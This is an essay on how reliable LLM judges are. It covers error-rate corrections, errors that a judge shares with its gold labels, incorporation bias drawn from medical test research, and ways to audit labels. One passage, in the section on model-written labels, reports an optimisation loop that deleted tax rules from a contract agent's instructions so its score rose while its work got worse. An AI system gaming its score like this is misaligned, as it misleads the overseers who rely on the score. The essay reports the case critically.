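A judge's error rates seem to vary with the systems it compares. In the Chatbot Arena data, Chen and colleagues estimated GPT-4o mini's specificity at 0.74 when it compared Claude Opus 4 with Gemini 2.5 Flash, but 0.44 when it compared Claude Opus 4 with Qwen3-235B. Each estimate comes from fewer than 50 labels, so chance may account for some of the difference.

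Fiedler tested the effect with larger gold sets on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. The systems were Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and the judges were Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B. Each judge saw a question and a system's reasoning, without the final answer letter, and decided whether the reasoning led to the correct answer. The key showed whether the system's letter was right. One third of the questions formed the gold sets, about 240 in biology and 430 in maths.

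| Subject and judge | J for Gemma 3 | J for Qwen 2.5 | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 | −0.12 (−0.25 to 0.02) |
| Maths, Gemma 4 | 0.64 | 0.67 | −0.03 (−0.14 to 0.08) |
| Biology, Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 | −0.29 (−0.46 to −0.13) |
| Biology, Gemma 4 | 0.18 | 0.53 | −0.35 (−0.51 to −0.19) |

Fiedler then estimated how much more accurate Gemma 3 was than Qwen 2.5. One version of the Rogan–Gladen correction applied the judge's error rates, estimated from labels on Qwen's outputs, to both systems, as an evaluator might when comparing a new model with one whose outputs people have already labelled. The other methods in this table used labels for both systems. All figures are in percentage points.

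| Gemma 3's lead over Qwen 2.5 | Maths, Mistral Large | Maths, Gemma 4 | Biology, Mistral Large | Biology, Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True lead | +0.3 | +0.3 | +4.8 | +4.8 |
| Raw pass rates | −4.6 | −3.8 | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, Qwen's error rates for both | −8.9 | −5.7 | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −3.7 | −0.8 | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, separate labels | −0.7 | −0.4 | +14.2 | +13.3 |

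Gemma 3 was the better system in biology, but the raw scores put it well behind, and correcting both systems' scores with Qwen's error rates put it further behind. The 95% interval for the estimate of −33.0 ran from −49.3 to −19.4, so a reader would have had no reason to suspect that the sign was wrong.

Fiedler attributes the problem in biology especially to low specificity for Gemma 3, but the published rates point more to low sensitivity. Mistral Large passed 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma 3's, while its specificity was low for both, at 0.40 for Qwen and 0.35 for Gemma 3. Some of its rejections of correct answers may have been reasonable, because the judge had to decide whether the reasoning was sufficient, and thin reasoning can still end in the right letter.

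Measuring the error rates separately avoided the confident wrong answer, but the resulting interval was so wide that it was nearly useless. With Mistral Large in biology, it ran from −63.5 to +52.8. PPI++ got the sign right in biology but overstated the lead, and both of its intervals lay entirely above the true value. PPI++ relies mostly on the gold labels when the judge is poor, so part of this error may be because the third of the questions with gold labels was unrepresentative.

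Even if the interval for a difference in J includes zero, sharing error rates may not be safe. Both maths intervals include zero, yet the shared correction gave Qwen a clear lead when the systems were almost equal. The interval for Mistral Large includes a difference of 0.25, and even a small mismatch in error rates can matter when the true gap between systems is near zero.

A judge can also compare two models correctly while scoring both very inaccurately. On law questions, Mistral Large, as the judge, passed 72% of Gemma 3's answers and 70% of Qwen's, but only 33% and 31% were correct. It inflated both scores by about the same amount, so the raw gap of 2.5 points was almost the same as the true gap of 2.6.

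Sharing error rates across models sometimes works. Jain and colleagues assumed that each judge had the same error rates for every model that wrote feedback, and estimated the judges' error rates and the models' accuracies together. With expert labels for five models, their largest error in estimating a model's accuracy was 1.2 points, compared with 2.8 for the best panel vote. This is encouraging, but they could check it on only six models doing one task. An evaluator needs at least some labels for each system's outputs to find out whether its case is closer to theirs or to Fiedler's biology questions.

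### Which judgments the error rates describe

A judge's error rates also depend on the kind of item. In Fiedler's study, Mistral Large's J when judging Qwen 2.5 was 0.52 in maths, 0.45 in engineering, 0.38 in biology and 0.18 in law. Norman and colleagues ranked their 21 judges by κ on each benchmark, and Llama 3.3 70B was fifth on MT-Bench but twentieth on JudgeBench. A good result on a public benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how well a judge will do on a shop's customer questions.

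The overall rates can change even if the judge and the assistant stay the same. If the shop's judge makes more mistakes on holiday returns than on routine questions, its error rate will rise in December, when more customers ask about holiday returns. The shop can prepare for this by measuring the two kinds of question separately. Norman and colleagues warn that providers sometimes update a hosted model without announcing it, so the shop should also record the date and version of the judge.

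Within those limits, and if the labels are right, a sound calibration shows the size and direction of the judge's application errors. The shop can say that in February this version of the judge passed about 90% of this assistant's correct answers to questions about deliveries and returns, and about 30% of its incorrect ones. Together, these errors raised the assistant's score from about 60% to 66%.

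## What agreement cannot show when judge and gold set share a source

The shop's corrected score of 60% is right only if its staff labelled the gold answers correctly. Somebody can investigate when the judge and the staff disagree, but if both make the same mistake, they agree and nothing looks wrong.

Shared mistakes are most likely with a same-source judge, which is one built, tuned or prompted from the labels, rubric, key or annotators that also produced the gold set. The shop's judge is one if the staff label from the old policy page, and so is a judge trained on earlier labels from the same annotators. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) notes that judges fine-tuned on human evaluations inherit their labellers' biases. If those people also label the gold set, the judge will be marked correct when it repeats their biases.

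### How shared errors raise agreement

Suppose every verdict is either a pass or a fail. The judge is wrong on a share a of the answers, the gold label is wrong on a share b, and both are wrong on a share c. With only two possible verdicts, two graders who are both wrong about an answer must agree with each other. They disagree only when one is right and the other is wrong. The judge alone is wrong on a − c of the answers and the label alone on b − c, so

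disagreement = (a − c) + (b − c) = a + b − 2c.

If the judge and the labels are each wrong on 10% of the answers, the disagreement can be anything from 20% to nothing, depending on how many errors they share:

| Errors in common | c | Disagreement | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| As many as chance would produce | 0.01 | 0.18 | 82% |
| Half | 0.05 | 0.10 | 90% |
| All | 0.10 | 0 | 100% |

The judge is right on 90% of the answers in every row. An evaluator sees only the disagreement and cannot work out a, b and c from that one number.

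An evaluator who trusts the labels takes the disagreement rate as the judge's error rate. By the formula, this estimate differs from the true error rate, a, by b − 2c. The judge therefore looks worse than it is if it shares fewer than half of the labels' errors, and better if it shares more than half.

Shared errors are a little easier to notice when there are more than two possible verdicts. Two graders who sort answers into five categories can both be wrong and still disagree, so agreement hides only identical mistakes.

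### A wrong rule in both the rubric and the labels

Suppose 600 of the assistant's 1,000 answers are correct. Another 100 give customers with December deliveries the old 30-day deadline, and the remaining 300 are wrong for unrelated reasons. The rubric's author copied last year's policy page, so the rubric accepts the 600 correct answers and the 100 with the old deadline. To separate the rubric's effect from the judge's own errors, we also suppose the judge follows the rubric perfectly, so it passes 700 answers.

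The staff label a random sample using the same page, and they too accept the old deadline. The judge matches all their labels, so its measured sensitivity and specificity are both 1 and the correction leaves its score at 70%. Its true specificity is 0.75, because it passes 100 of the 400 wrong answers.

The shop then tries a second judge that works from the current policy and makes no mistakes. This judge passes 600 answers, so its raw score is exactly right. But it fails the 100 answers with the old deadline, which the staff consider correct, so its measured sensitivity is 600/700, or 0.857. Its measured specificity is 1. The Rogan–Gladen correction gives

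(0.60 + 1 − 1) / (0.857 + 1 − 1) = 0.70,

which replaces the right score with the wrong one.

A third judge uses the old page and is also too strict, because it fails 100 correct answers that don't mention an order number. It passes 500 correct answers and 100 wrong ones. These are the expected results for all three judges:

| | Same-source judge | Error-free judge | Same-source judge, too strict |
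|---|---|---|---|
| True share of verdicts that are right | 90% | 100% | 80% |
| Agreement with the staff | 100% | 90% | 90% |
| Measured sensitivity | 1 | 0.857 | 0.857 |
| Measured specificity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Raw score | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| Corrected score | 70% | 70% | 70% |

If the shop chose a judge by its agreement with the gold set, it would pick the one that repeats the staff's mistake over the one that makes no errors. It also could not tell the error-free judge from the worst of the three, because their measured results are identical.

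All three corrected scores are 70% because the correction estimates the share of answers the staff would accept, which is the same whichever judge is used. Prediction-powered inference estimates the same share, since it starts from the proportion of gold answers that the staff labelled correct.

Labelling more answers from the old page would only make the shop more confident in the wrong score. With 200 gold labels, the approximate 95% margin is 2.8 points for the same-source judge, which has the wrong rubric, and 5.9 points for the error-free one. Both intervals already exclude the true score of 60%.

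### Settling disagreements before correcting the score

The shop could have avoided the bad correction by looking at the answers on which the error-free judge and the staff disagreed. A gold set of 200 would contain roughly 20 of them, all about December deliveries. If the shop checked those answers with the manager responsible for the returns policy, it would relabel them as incorrect. The judge's measured sensitivity would rise to 1, and the corrected score would fall to 60%.

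When two pass-or-fail verdicts disagree, one of them must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which. The over-strict judge also disagrees with the staff on about 20 gold answers, but the staff are right every time. The shop would learn that this judge has a problem with order numbers and find no reason to doubt the old policy page. Whoever settles the disagreements therefore has to check each answer against something that neither side used, preferably without knowing which verdict came from the judge. Always siding with the staff would preserve their mistakes, and the test would be pointless if the judge always won.

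Even a perfect adjudicator corrects only the labels that the judge disputes. The labels' error rate falls from b to c, and the judge's measured error rate becomes a − c, which is still too low if c is large. Suppose a judge accepts the old deadline in 50 of the 100 affected answers and rejects it in the other 50. Adjudication would correct the labels for the 50 rejected answers, and the corrected score would be 65%. With the original same-source judge, there would be nothing to adjudicate. The shop has to check answers on which the judge and the staff agree to find the remaining mistakes.

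### Giving judges different reference answers

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, changed the source of a judge's criterion while keeping the human labels fixed. They collected six models' answers to 160 new questions on business and finance and 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Three analysts with finance degrees labelled each of the 1,200 answers, and the researchers dropped the 13% on which the analysts reached no clear verdict.

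Five of the models then served as judges. In one task, a judge saw a correct and an incorrect answer to the same question and had to pick the better one. It received either no reference answer, a reference that it had written itself, or one that people had written or corrected. The researchers also recorded whether the judge had answered the question correctly when it was one of the models being tested. The results for GPT-4o, as Cohen's κ with the analysts' labels, were:

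| Reference answer | All questions | Questions GPT-4o answered correctly | Questions GPT-4o got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Written by GPT-4o | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Written or corrected by people | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o's own references raised its overall agreement from 0.47 to 0.64, but all of the gain came from questions it could already answer. On questions it could not answer, its references contained the same kind of mistake it was supposed to catch, and its agreement fell from 0.28 to 0.14, barely better than chance. That fall is within the margin of error, so the references may not have done harm there, but they did not help. Llama 3.3 70B showed the same pattern, with a κ of 0.74 on questions it could answer and 0.19 on those it could not.

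This weakness is visible only because the analysts did not work from GPT-4o's references. If GPT-4o had also supplied the gold labels, its wrong references would have matched those labels, and the lowest-scoring column in the table could have scored among the highest.

Krumdick and colleagues also produced criterion errors on purpose by editing the human references so that each kept its style but reached a wrong answer. They tested these references on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. Agreement with the analysts was 0.69 with the good human references, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with the wrong ones. An unrelated reference from another question gave 0.50, so a plausible wrong reference was worse than an irrelevant one. Judges given a wrong reference mostly followed it and marked correct answers wrong, although they sometimes identified the error and overruled it.

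Wrong references also occur without anyone planting them. GPT-4 wrote the original references for the 40 MT-Bench questions, and the researchers found 15 of them incorrect or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The reference contains a sign error that leads to an area of 0 and the false conclusion that the three points lie on a line. The correct area is 3. A judge that followed this reference would fail every model that answered correctly, and it would agree perfectly with annotators who marked from the same reference.

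The study has a milder form of the same problem. The analysts saw the same human references as the judges, so the κ of 0.85 cannot reveal mistakes in those references. These are probably rare, since the team checked each new reference at least twice and the analysts could consult other material. But the human references' advantage may come partly from judges and analysts seeing the same text.

Krumdick and colleagues conclude that a weak judge using good references can agree with people more than a strong judge using its own. This held when the judges graded one answer at a time. Agreement was 0.63 for Qwen 2.5 7B with human references and 0.52 for GPT-4o with its own. When the judges compared two answers, GPT-4o agreed with people more, scoring 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56.

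### Labels that a model wrote

A judge can also share errors with the gold set when a model wrote the labels. Wahi's code-quality benchmark has 54 directories of code, rated from 1 to 5. Senior engineers rated 15 of them and resolved disagreements by consensus. Wahi then tuned a model until its ratings came within 0.3 points of the engineers' on average, and used it to rate the other 39.

A model could meet the target average error of 0.3 even if it missed by three points on one directory in ten, as long as it matched the engineers on the other nine. The judge made an error of that size on a program that would eventually crash because it reserved memory in a busy loop and never released it. The judge praised the code as conventional and gave its robustness a 4, while the human expert gave it a 1. If the labelling model had rated the program instead of the expert, and had also given it a 4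 because of its tidy style, the benchmark would have recorded a perfect match.

The published figures don't show whether this happened. Wahi tuned one version of the judge's instructions on 15 directories. It matched the human ratings on 12 of those 15 (80%) but matched the references on only 28 of all 54 (51.9%), which leaves 16 of the other 39 (41%). Wahi attributes the drop to overfitting. But if those 15 are the directories that the engineers rated, the two groups also have different kinds of labels, so the comparison can't separate the effect of overfitting from the effect of the labels. It does suggest that model-written labels don't guarantee high agreement with a model judge. Wahi describes the arrangement as a weakness and says the alternative was to have no benchmark at all.

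A result can be meaningless when the labels come from the same pipeline as the judge. *Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, 2026) describes a rule that had 100% sensitivity "by construction" on its own pipeline's labels but agreed with a blinded AI reader on only 73% of 44 cases.

Wahi also describes a system that an automatic loop "corrected" towards a wrong label. Contract reviewers had marked clauses that broke company policy, and a program converted their feedback into gold labels. The program labelled a clause compliant whenever a certain piece of text was missing from its record, even if the reviewer's comment described a violation. As a result, a contract without legally required tax clauses went into the gold set as compliant.

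The agent under test correctly reported the missing clauses, but the judge followed the label and marked the report as a false alarm. To remove such failures, the optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the agent's instructions, which raised the agent's score but made its work worse. The loop treated the label as correct when the agent disagreed with it. The reviewer's comment would have shown which was right, but nobody read it before the optimiser acted.

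### The same problem in medical testing

Medical researchers have studied this problem for decades. They evaluate a new test, the index test, against a reference standard that establishes who has the disease. Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978), in *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, asked why many tests that first looked promising had proved worthless. One cause was that doctors did not interpret the test and establish the diagnosis independently, which may make a test look better than it is.

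The clearest case is incorporation bias, which arises when the index test is part of the reference standard. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* illustrates it with a study of whether a hand X-ray can predict which finger fractures need surgery. If the reference standard is whether the patient had surgery, the X-ray helped cause the outcome it is meant to predict, because the surgeons will have looked at it when they decided. The paper found the same fault in all three police studies it reviewed, which used one sobriety test as both the index test and the reference for impairment. According to *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology*, incorporation bias raises both sensitivity and specificity, and it often occurs when the reference is a clinician's judgement.

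This bias also distorts comparisons between tests. *Early-Onset Neonatal Sepsis* reviewed 18 studies of a blood test for infection in newborns. In 10 of them, the older comparison test was also part of the reference standard. This gives the older test an advantage for the same reason that the shop's same-source judge agreed with the staff more often than an error-free judge did.

AI evaluations can have incorporation bias in the same literal sense. Alsayed (2026), in *When AI Should Not Decide*, tested ways of scoring job interviews on 216 synthetic answers. One method made a recommendation only if three rewordings of an answer all led to the same one. A secondary set of reference labels used the same rule, so Alsayed did not treat agreement with it as independent validation. Sharing the rule did not visibly help the method, since its disagreement was 7.1% with these labels and 3.8% with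 the primary ones.

The primary labels were not fully independent either, because they were AI-assisted and most came from the same model family that had written the answers. Alsayed therefore reports the 3.8% as disagreement with provisional references rather than as an error rate.

Two tests can also share errors when neither is part of the other. Kohn, Carpenter and Newman, in *Understanding the Direction of Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Test Accuracy*, list bias from an imperfect gold standard separately from incorporation bias. In a constructed example from *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*, 100 people have typhoid, the reference test detects 50 of them and the index test detects 80. If the tests err independently, the index test will detect 40 of the reference test's 50 cases, which gives the correct sensitivity of 80%. If their results among the sick have a correlation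 of 0.4, perhaps because both miss mild infections, it will detect 48 of the 50. Its sensitivity then appears to be 96%, although it still detects only 80 of the 100.

An imperfect reference can also make a good test look bad, as happened when the error-free judge was scored against the staff's labels. *Different latent class models were used and evaluated* analysed tests for campylobacter, a gut infection, on samples from 623 patients. The usual reference, a bacterial culture, misses some infections, so when a better test detects one of these, it is counted as a false positive. Treating the culture as perfect made every test being evaluated look less accurate than it was.

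*Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* reports that a classifier's accuracy usually looks too low when its errors are independent of the reference's errors, and too high when the two are strongly correlated. It adds that independence is often an unsafe assumption, especially when the classifier and the reference depend on the same process. Under the disagreement formula, accuracy goes from looking too low to looking too high as c rises past b/2.

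The effect of shared errors is hard to correct statistically. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* simulated an index test with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.8 and a reference with 0.9 for both. With independent errors, both are wrong on 2% of patients, and by the disagreement formula they agree on 74%. In one of the paper's scenarios with dependent errors, both are wrong on 7%, so they agree on 84%, which is more than the index test's true accuracy of 80%. All the correction methods in the study performed poorly when errors were dependent, which the paper describes as expected because the methods assume independent errors.

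Comparing a judge with a gold set leaves too many unknowns. The comparison produces four counts, one for each combination of pass and fail, and only three are independent once the total is known. But there are seven unknowns: the true share of correct answers, the sensitivity and specificity of both the judge and the gold labels, and how often both err together on correct answers and on incorrect ones. Very different combinations of these seven can produce the same four counts, as the error-free and over-strict judges did.

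Latent class models reduce the problem by adding tests and estimating the unknown true diagnosis from the pattern of results, but someone must still specify which tests may share errors. In the campylobacter study, the best model allowed for shared errors among three tests that use a similar method. When the index test is part of the definition of the disease, more data may not help. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation* reviewed studies in which tongue appearance was, or may have been, one of the criteria for the syndrome it was supposed to detect, and concluded that "no meta-analytic adjustment can restore the missing independence".

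### Which labelling mistakes leave a trace

Some labelling mistakes can be found without an outside source. If the staff label one December answer correct and 19 nearly identical ones incorrect, the contradiction is easy to spot. A cross-validated model can find less obvious cases. The shop trains a model on four fifths of the labels, uses it to predict the remaining fifth, and repeats this for each of the other fifths. A person should recheck any answer for which the model confidently predicts the opposite label.

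This works because most of the labels teach the model the right rule. If the staff took all 20 December labels from the old page, the model would learn the old rule, its predictions would match every label, and it would flag none of them. If a staff member had labelled one of the 20 by the current policy, the model would flag that correct label as suspicious.

One of the 47 contract cases in Wahi's report contained an isolated mistake. It required the agent to report a full stop in a standard introduction as a serious violation, so every honest run failed the case. This mistake later inspired the canary cases.

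The faulty conversion program's mistake was systematic because it could affect every record without the expected text. If similar records all had the same fault, comparing their labels with each other would not have revealed it. The labels did, however, contradict the reviewers' written comments. Evaluators should therefore keep annotators' reasons as well as their verdicts, because a reason can preserve information that the label has lost.

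A gold set that shares a source with the judge fails only as a test of the rubric itself. It can still expose errors in applying the rubric, since careful staff will disagree with a judge that misreads a date.

### When everyone shares some source

Requiring completely separate sources would rule out every gold set. Annotators have read much of the same public text that language models are trained on, and experts in a field often learned from the same textbooks. Even the returns manager may be thinking of last year's policy when an employee asks about a deadline.

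But a shared source does harm only through the mistakes it causes. If the judge and the staff both use the current policy page, and the page is right, the page adds nothing to c. An experiment by Krumdick and colleagues gives some support for this, since whether a reference was correct seems to have mattered more than who wrote it. Judges reached a κ of 0.61 with GPT-4o's own reference answers, once people had verified them as correct, and 0.69 with human references. The difference was not statistically significant.

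Sharing is therefore a matter of degree, and c is the relevant measure of it. A shared error is also an error in the labels, so c cannot be larger than b, which limits how misleading the gold set can be. The judge's true error rate is at most the measured disagreement plus b. If the judge disagrees with 8% of the labels and at most 3% of the labels are wrong, the judge is wrong on between 5% and 11% of the answers, whatever the judge and the labels have in common. If 10% of the labels could be wrong, the range is 0% to 18%. Wrong labels can also move the corrected score by no more than b, apart from sampling error. The shop's score was off by the full 10 points because all its labelling errors were in the same direction.

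The shop can make its labels more trustworthy by checking them carefully, even if it cannot remove every shared influence. Someone who does not rely on the suspect source has to estimate b, because anyone who does will miss the same mistakes.

Moderate sharing may also do little harm to a comparison between two judges. In simulations for *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, an imperfect reference caused only limited bias in the difference between two tests' sensitivities or specificities under realistic conditions. The bias was strong only when one test's errors were closely correlated with the reference's and the other's were not. The shop is in this situation if it compares a judge that uses the old page with one that uses the current policy.

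The shop can decide which shared sources to check first by asking how many verdicts would be wrong if each source were wrong. If the judge and the staff both consult a policy page for every return deadline, an error on that page can cause 100 wrong answers out of 1,000 to be marked correct. The general habits of English they share will rarely affect a verdict on a deadline.

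## Finding errors that the judge and the gold set share

If the shop suspects its old policy page, it can check the page. Otherwise, someone has to look for mistakes among answers that seem settled. The table lists ways to do this, roughly from least to most effort. The test of length and formatting is out of order, since it needs only a short program.

| Procedure | What it needs | What it can miss |
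|---|---|---|
| Relabel answers on which the judge and the gold set agree | An outsider and a few dozen answers | Rare errors, and errors the outsider also makes |
| Audit the disagreements | An auditor, and evidence for both verdicts | Errors that the judge and the labels have in common |
| Edit items in ways that should or should not change the verdict | Someone who knows which edits matter | Rules that nobody thinks to test |
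| Predict the gold labels from length and formatting | A short program and no new labels | Wrong labels that follow no surface pattern |
| Add a third grader | Another full set of verdicts, from a different source | Errors that two of the graders share |
| Compare verdicts with later outcomes | Records, and time | Answers whose outcome nobody records |

### Relabelling answers that nobody disputes

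Shared errors are found among the answers on which the judge and the gold label agree. The simplest check is to give a random sample of these answers to an outsider, who labels them without seeing the judge's verdict or the gold label and without using the suspect source. For the shop, the outsider could be the manager who sets the returns policy.

If a share r of the agreed answers is wrong, the chance that n random ones are all right is (1 − r)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of drawing at least one wrong answer, the shop needs

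n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r).

| Share of agreed answers that are wrong | Answers to relabel |
|---|---|
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |

The shop can also use the table to interpret a check that finds no mistakes. If the manager relabels 29 of the agreed answers and all are correct, the shop can be 95% confident that no more than about 10% of the agreed answers are wrong. Lowering that limit to 2% would take 149 answers with no mistakes.

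The shop could save some work by relabelling only the answers that both the judge and the staff passed. In the earlier example, both passed 700 answers, including the 100 with the old December deadline. One in seven of those passes is wrong, so relabelling 20 of them would be enough. But this would miss correct answers that both had rejected.

These sample sizes assume that the outsider recognises every wrong answer, which even experts often fail to do. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check claims in AI-written research reports on questions from their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers. The researchers made four in five of these tests by adding an error to a real sentence, for example by reversing cause and effect. The rest were narrow claims they had checked against the cited source.

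The specialists were right on only 60.8% of the hidden tests, although they knew that their full pay depended on passing them. The tests had four false claims for every true one, so the specialists must have missed between 24% and 49% of the planted errors. If 10% of the answers are wrong and an outsider misses half of those, the shop needs 59 answers instead of 29.

The shop could also hide test answers in the batch, using ones whose correct verdict it has already established from the current policy, to measure how often its outsider overlooks a mistake. Adding a few disputed answers would also keep the outsider from assuming that everything in the batch is probably fine.

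If the outsider finds a wrong December answer, the shop should look for the cause as well as correct the label, because the old policy page will have affected every other answer about December deliveries, including those outside the sample.

### Auditing disagreements before scoring

Disagreements between the judge and the gold set are easier to find than shared errors, but evaluators often treat them all as mistakes by the judge. Huang and colleagues propose a protocol called audit-then-score, which can change the gold labels. Their benchmark, DeepFact-Bench, stores a label and a written rationale for every claim. A fact-checking model that disagrees with a label has to submit its own verdict with evidence. An auditor compares this evidence with the label's rationale and changes the label if the model's case is stronger. The researchers then score the model against the revised labels.

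They tried this with the specialists as auditors and increasingly capable models as challengers. Accuracy on the hidden tests rose from 60.8% to 90.9% over four rounds. Amazon's *Ground truth is a process, not a dataset*, an account of the project for general readers, attributes the improvement to the change in the experts' task, since an auditor can compare two concrete cases instead of having to find and interpret all the evidence from scratch. That is plausible, but the models also improved between rounds, so the rise does not show how much the new role contributed.

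The protocol's main weakness is that it audits only disagreements. Using several challengers helps expose a wrong label only if at least one of them doesn't make the same mistake, so an evaluator still needs to relabel some of the claims where the challengers and the label agree.

A challenger can also influence the labels that determine its own score. DeepFact-Eval, Huang and colleagues' own fact-checker, is one of the agents that propose revisions. It scored 83.4% on the benchmark, compared with 69.1% for an earlier research agent and 58.5% for the best traditional fact-checker. Some of that lead may come from labels that changed because of evidence it supplied. Huang and colleagues keep numbered versions and a log of changes, so an evaluator could repeat the comparison without the labels that DeepFact-Eval helped change.

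They also tested a model as the auditor and report that it settled disputes successfully. A model auditor is cheaper, but it brings back the original problem if it makes the same mistakes as the challenger.

Even careful vetting by experts can leave many errors in a gold set. FrontierMath, a benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI, consists of very difficult problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that an update on 12 June 2026 addressed errors in 42% of the problems. Of the original 350 problems, Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12.

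Epoch AI's changelog does not record how the errors were found or how many of the corrections changed a final answer. The update is good evidence that expert vetting is not enough, but it does not show which check would have found the errors.

### Editing items to test the verdict

An edit test makes a small change whose effect on the correct verdict someone can state in advance, so it does not need gold labels. For example, the customer asks on 10 January whether she can still return her coat, and the assistant answers that it is too late. That answer is right if the coat arrived on 1 November, but changing the arrival date to 1 December makes it wrong, because the shop extends the deadline for December deliveries.

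The shop can show its judge both versions. A judge that works from the old page will pass both, which exposes the missing rule even if every gold label repeats the mistake. The shop should also try harmless edits, such as changing the colour of the coat, because a judge that changes its verdict after any edit would seem to apply the December rule even if it didn't.

Chen and colleagues ran both kinds of test in their August 2026 study of overreaching scientific claims. A model wrote the edits. Some widened a claim, for instance from "this basin" to "all basins", and others made one sound more certain by removing a word such as "may". The harmless edits changed the formatting, word order or tone.

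Three human annotators judged whether one sentence in each of 478 pairs claimed more than the evidence supported, without knowing which sentence was the edit or what the model had intended. Their work was necessary because they confirmed the intended effect for only 246 of the 288 edits meant to change the verdict. Some supposedly harmless edits also mattered. An early batch added phrases such as "as is well known", which assert something that the evidence may not support. The researchers dropped two of the five harmless types because the annotators disagreed so much about edits that added length.

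On the remaining edits, the seven judges kept their verdicts for an average of 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed them for only 31.9% of those that mattered. The rate for edits that mattered ranged from 9.3% for Llama 4 Scout to 56.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5. The judges changed their verdicts more often when an edit widened a claim (38.3%) than when it strengthened one (26.2%), and only 21% of the time when it removed a hedge.

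The researchers turned each judge's graded score into a verdict using a cut-off chosen so that every judge stayed steady on at least 90% of harmless edits. These figures therefore do not describe the judges' default behaviour. A different cut-off could make a judge more responsive but less steady.

How often a judge keeps its verdict after harmless edits does not limit how often it changes its verdict when it should, because the two rates come from different edits. Suppose a test uses 100 harmless edits and 100 that should change the verdict. A judge that passes everything keeps its verdict on all 200. A judge that reverses its verdict after any edit changes it on all 200. A judge that keeps its verdict on 95 of the harmless edits could change it on any number of the others, from 0 to 100. Chen and colleagues prove that every combination is possible, so making a judge steadier does not guarantee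 that it will notice a real error.

A judge can also change its verdict and be wrong both times. Suppose the coat arrived on 1 December, and the shop edits the assistant's answer from "you can return it until 31 January" to "you can return it until 31 December". A judge with the old page fails the first answer and passes the second. Chen and colleagues' measure would count this as a success, because it records only whether the verdict changed. The shop should write down the correct verdict for each version and check both of the judge's verdicts against them.

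Whoever writes the edits also needs the current policy. Someone working from the old page would expect the same verdict for the November and December coats and would count the judge's mistake as a success. The test can find problems only with rules that somebody thought to include.

### Predicting the gold labels from surface form

A judge's agreement with gold labels is weak evidence that it judges well if a simple program can reproduce those labels without understanding the answers. Suppose the shop's staff mostly labelled long answers correct and short ones incorrect. A judge that preferred long answers would often agree with them, even if it never checked a deadline.

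To test for this, Chen and colleagues trained simple predictors that used only surface features such as length, punctuation, formatting and the number of hedging words. They define the validation power of a label set as

VP = a_hum − a_imp,

where a_hum is the agreement that people reach with the labels and a_imp is the agreement of the best surface predictor. If VP is near zero, a judge can match the labels as well as people do without understanding the answers, so high agreement is not evidence that it applies the criterion.

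The predictor should receive the same input as the judge. On benchmarks where a judge compares two responses, the surface predictors also received both and chose one, so random guessing would be right half the time. They reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels on the four public sets of this kind.

| Label set | Labels matched from surface form alone |
|---|---|
| RM-Bench | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | 62.4% |
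| RewardBench 2 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench (human votes) | 67.4% |
| A set labelled by how its items were generated | 99.6% |

Each label in the last set records whether the process generated that response as the better or the worse of its pair. Nobody read the responses to decide the labels. If the process tends to make one kind longer, a program can recover the labels by counting words. This set comes from some of the same researchers and is an extreme case, but developers who build labelled data with a model could easily create a similar one.

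Attempts to remove such cues can create new ones. RewardBench tried to keep longer responses from having an advantage, but the shorter response is the right choice in 59.7% of its pairs. RM-Bench gives each response in three styles, which makes style less useful for guessing the label, and its result is the closest to chance.

A high surface score does not prove that the labels are wrong. People who voted on MT-Bench may have preferred longer answers because those answers were better, and Chen and colleagues could not separate this from a preference for length itself. They also did not measure how much the surface cues inflate judges' accuracy, which would have required relabeling the last set blindly and comparing each judge's accuracy on the old and new labels. They designed this comparison but did not do the extra annotation.

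The shop can run a version of this test on its 200 gold answers by training a predictor on the length and formatting of some answers and testing it on the rest. Always guessing "correct" would match 60% of the labels. If the predictor matches 78%, the judge's 82% agreement with the staff is weak evidence that its verdicts depend on the policy. The shop should then check the judge on the answers the predictor gets wrong, because a judge that relies on the same cues will do badly on them.

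This test would probably miss the mistake about the coat. Answers that give the old deadline can be as long and as well formatted as the others, so the predictor may do no better than guessing even though the labels are wrong.

### Adding a third grader

With a third set of verdicts, an evaluator can sometimes estimate every grader's error rates without treating any grader as the truth. Two graders' verdicts give only three independent figures, but there are five unknowns even if their errors are unrelated: the share of correct answers and each grader's sensitivity and specificity. Three graders' verdicts can combine in eight ways, which gives seven independent figures, enough to match the seven unknowns if their errors are also unrelated.

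The calculation works only if the graders' errors are independent given the truth. Among the correct answers, one grader's mistakes must not help predict another's, and the same must hold among the incorrect answers. This does not justify multiplying their overall error rates. Corrada-Emmanuel (2023), in *The logic of NTQR evaluations of noisy AI agents*, finds this error in reasoning in an earlier published solution.

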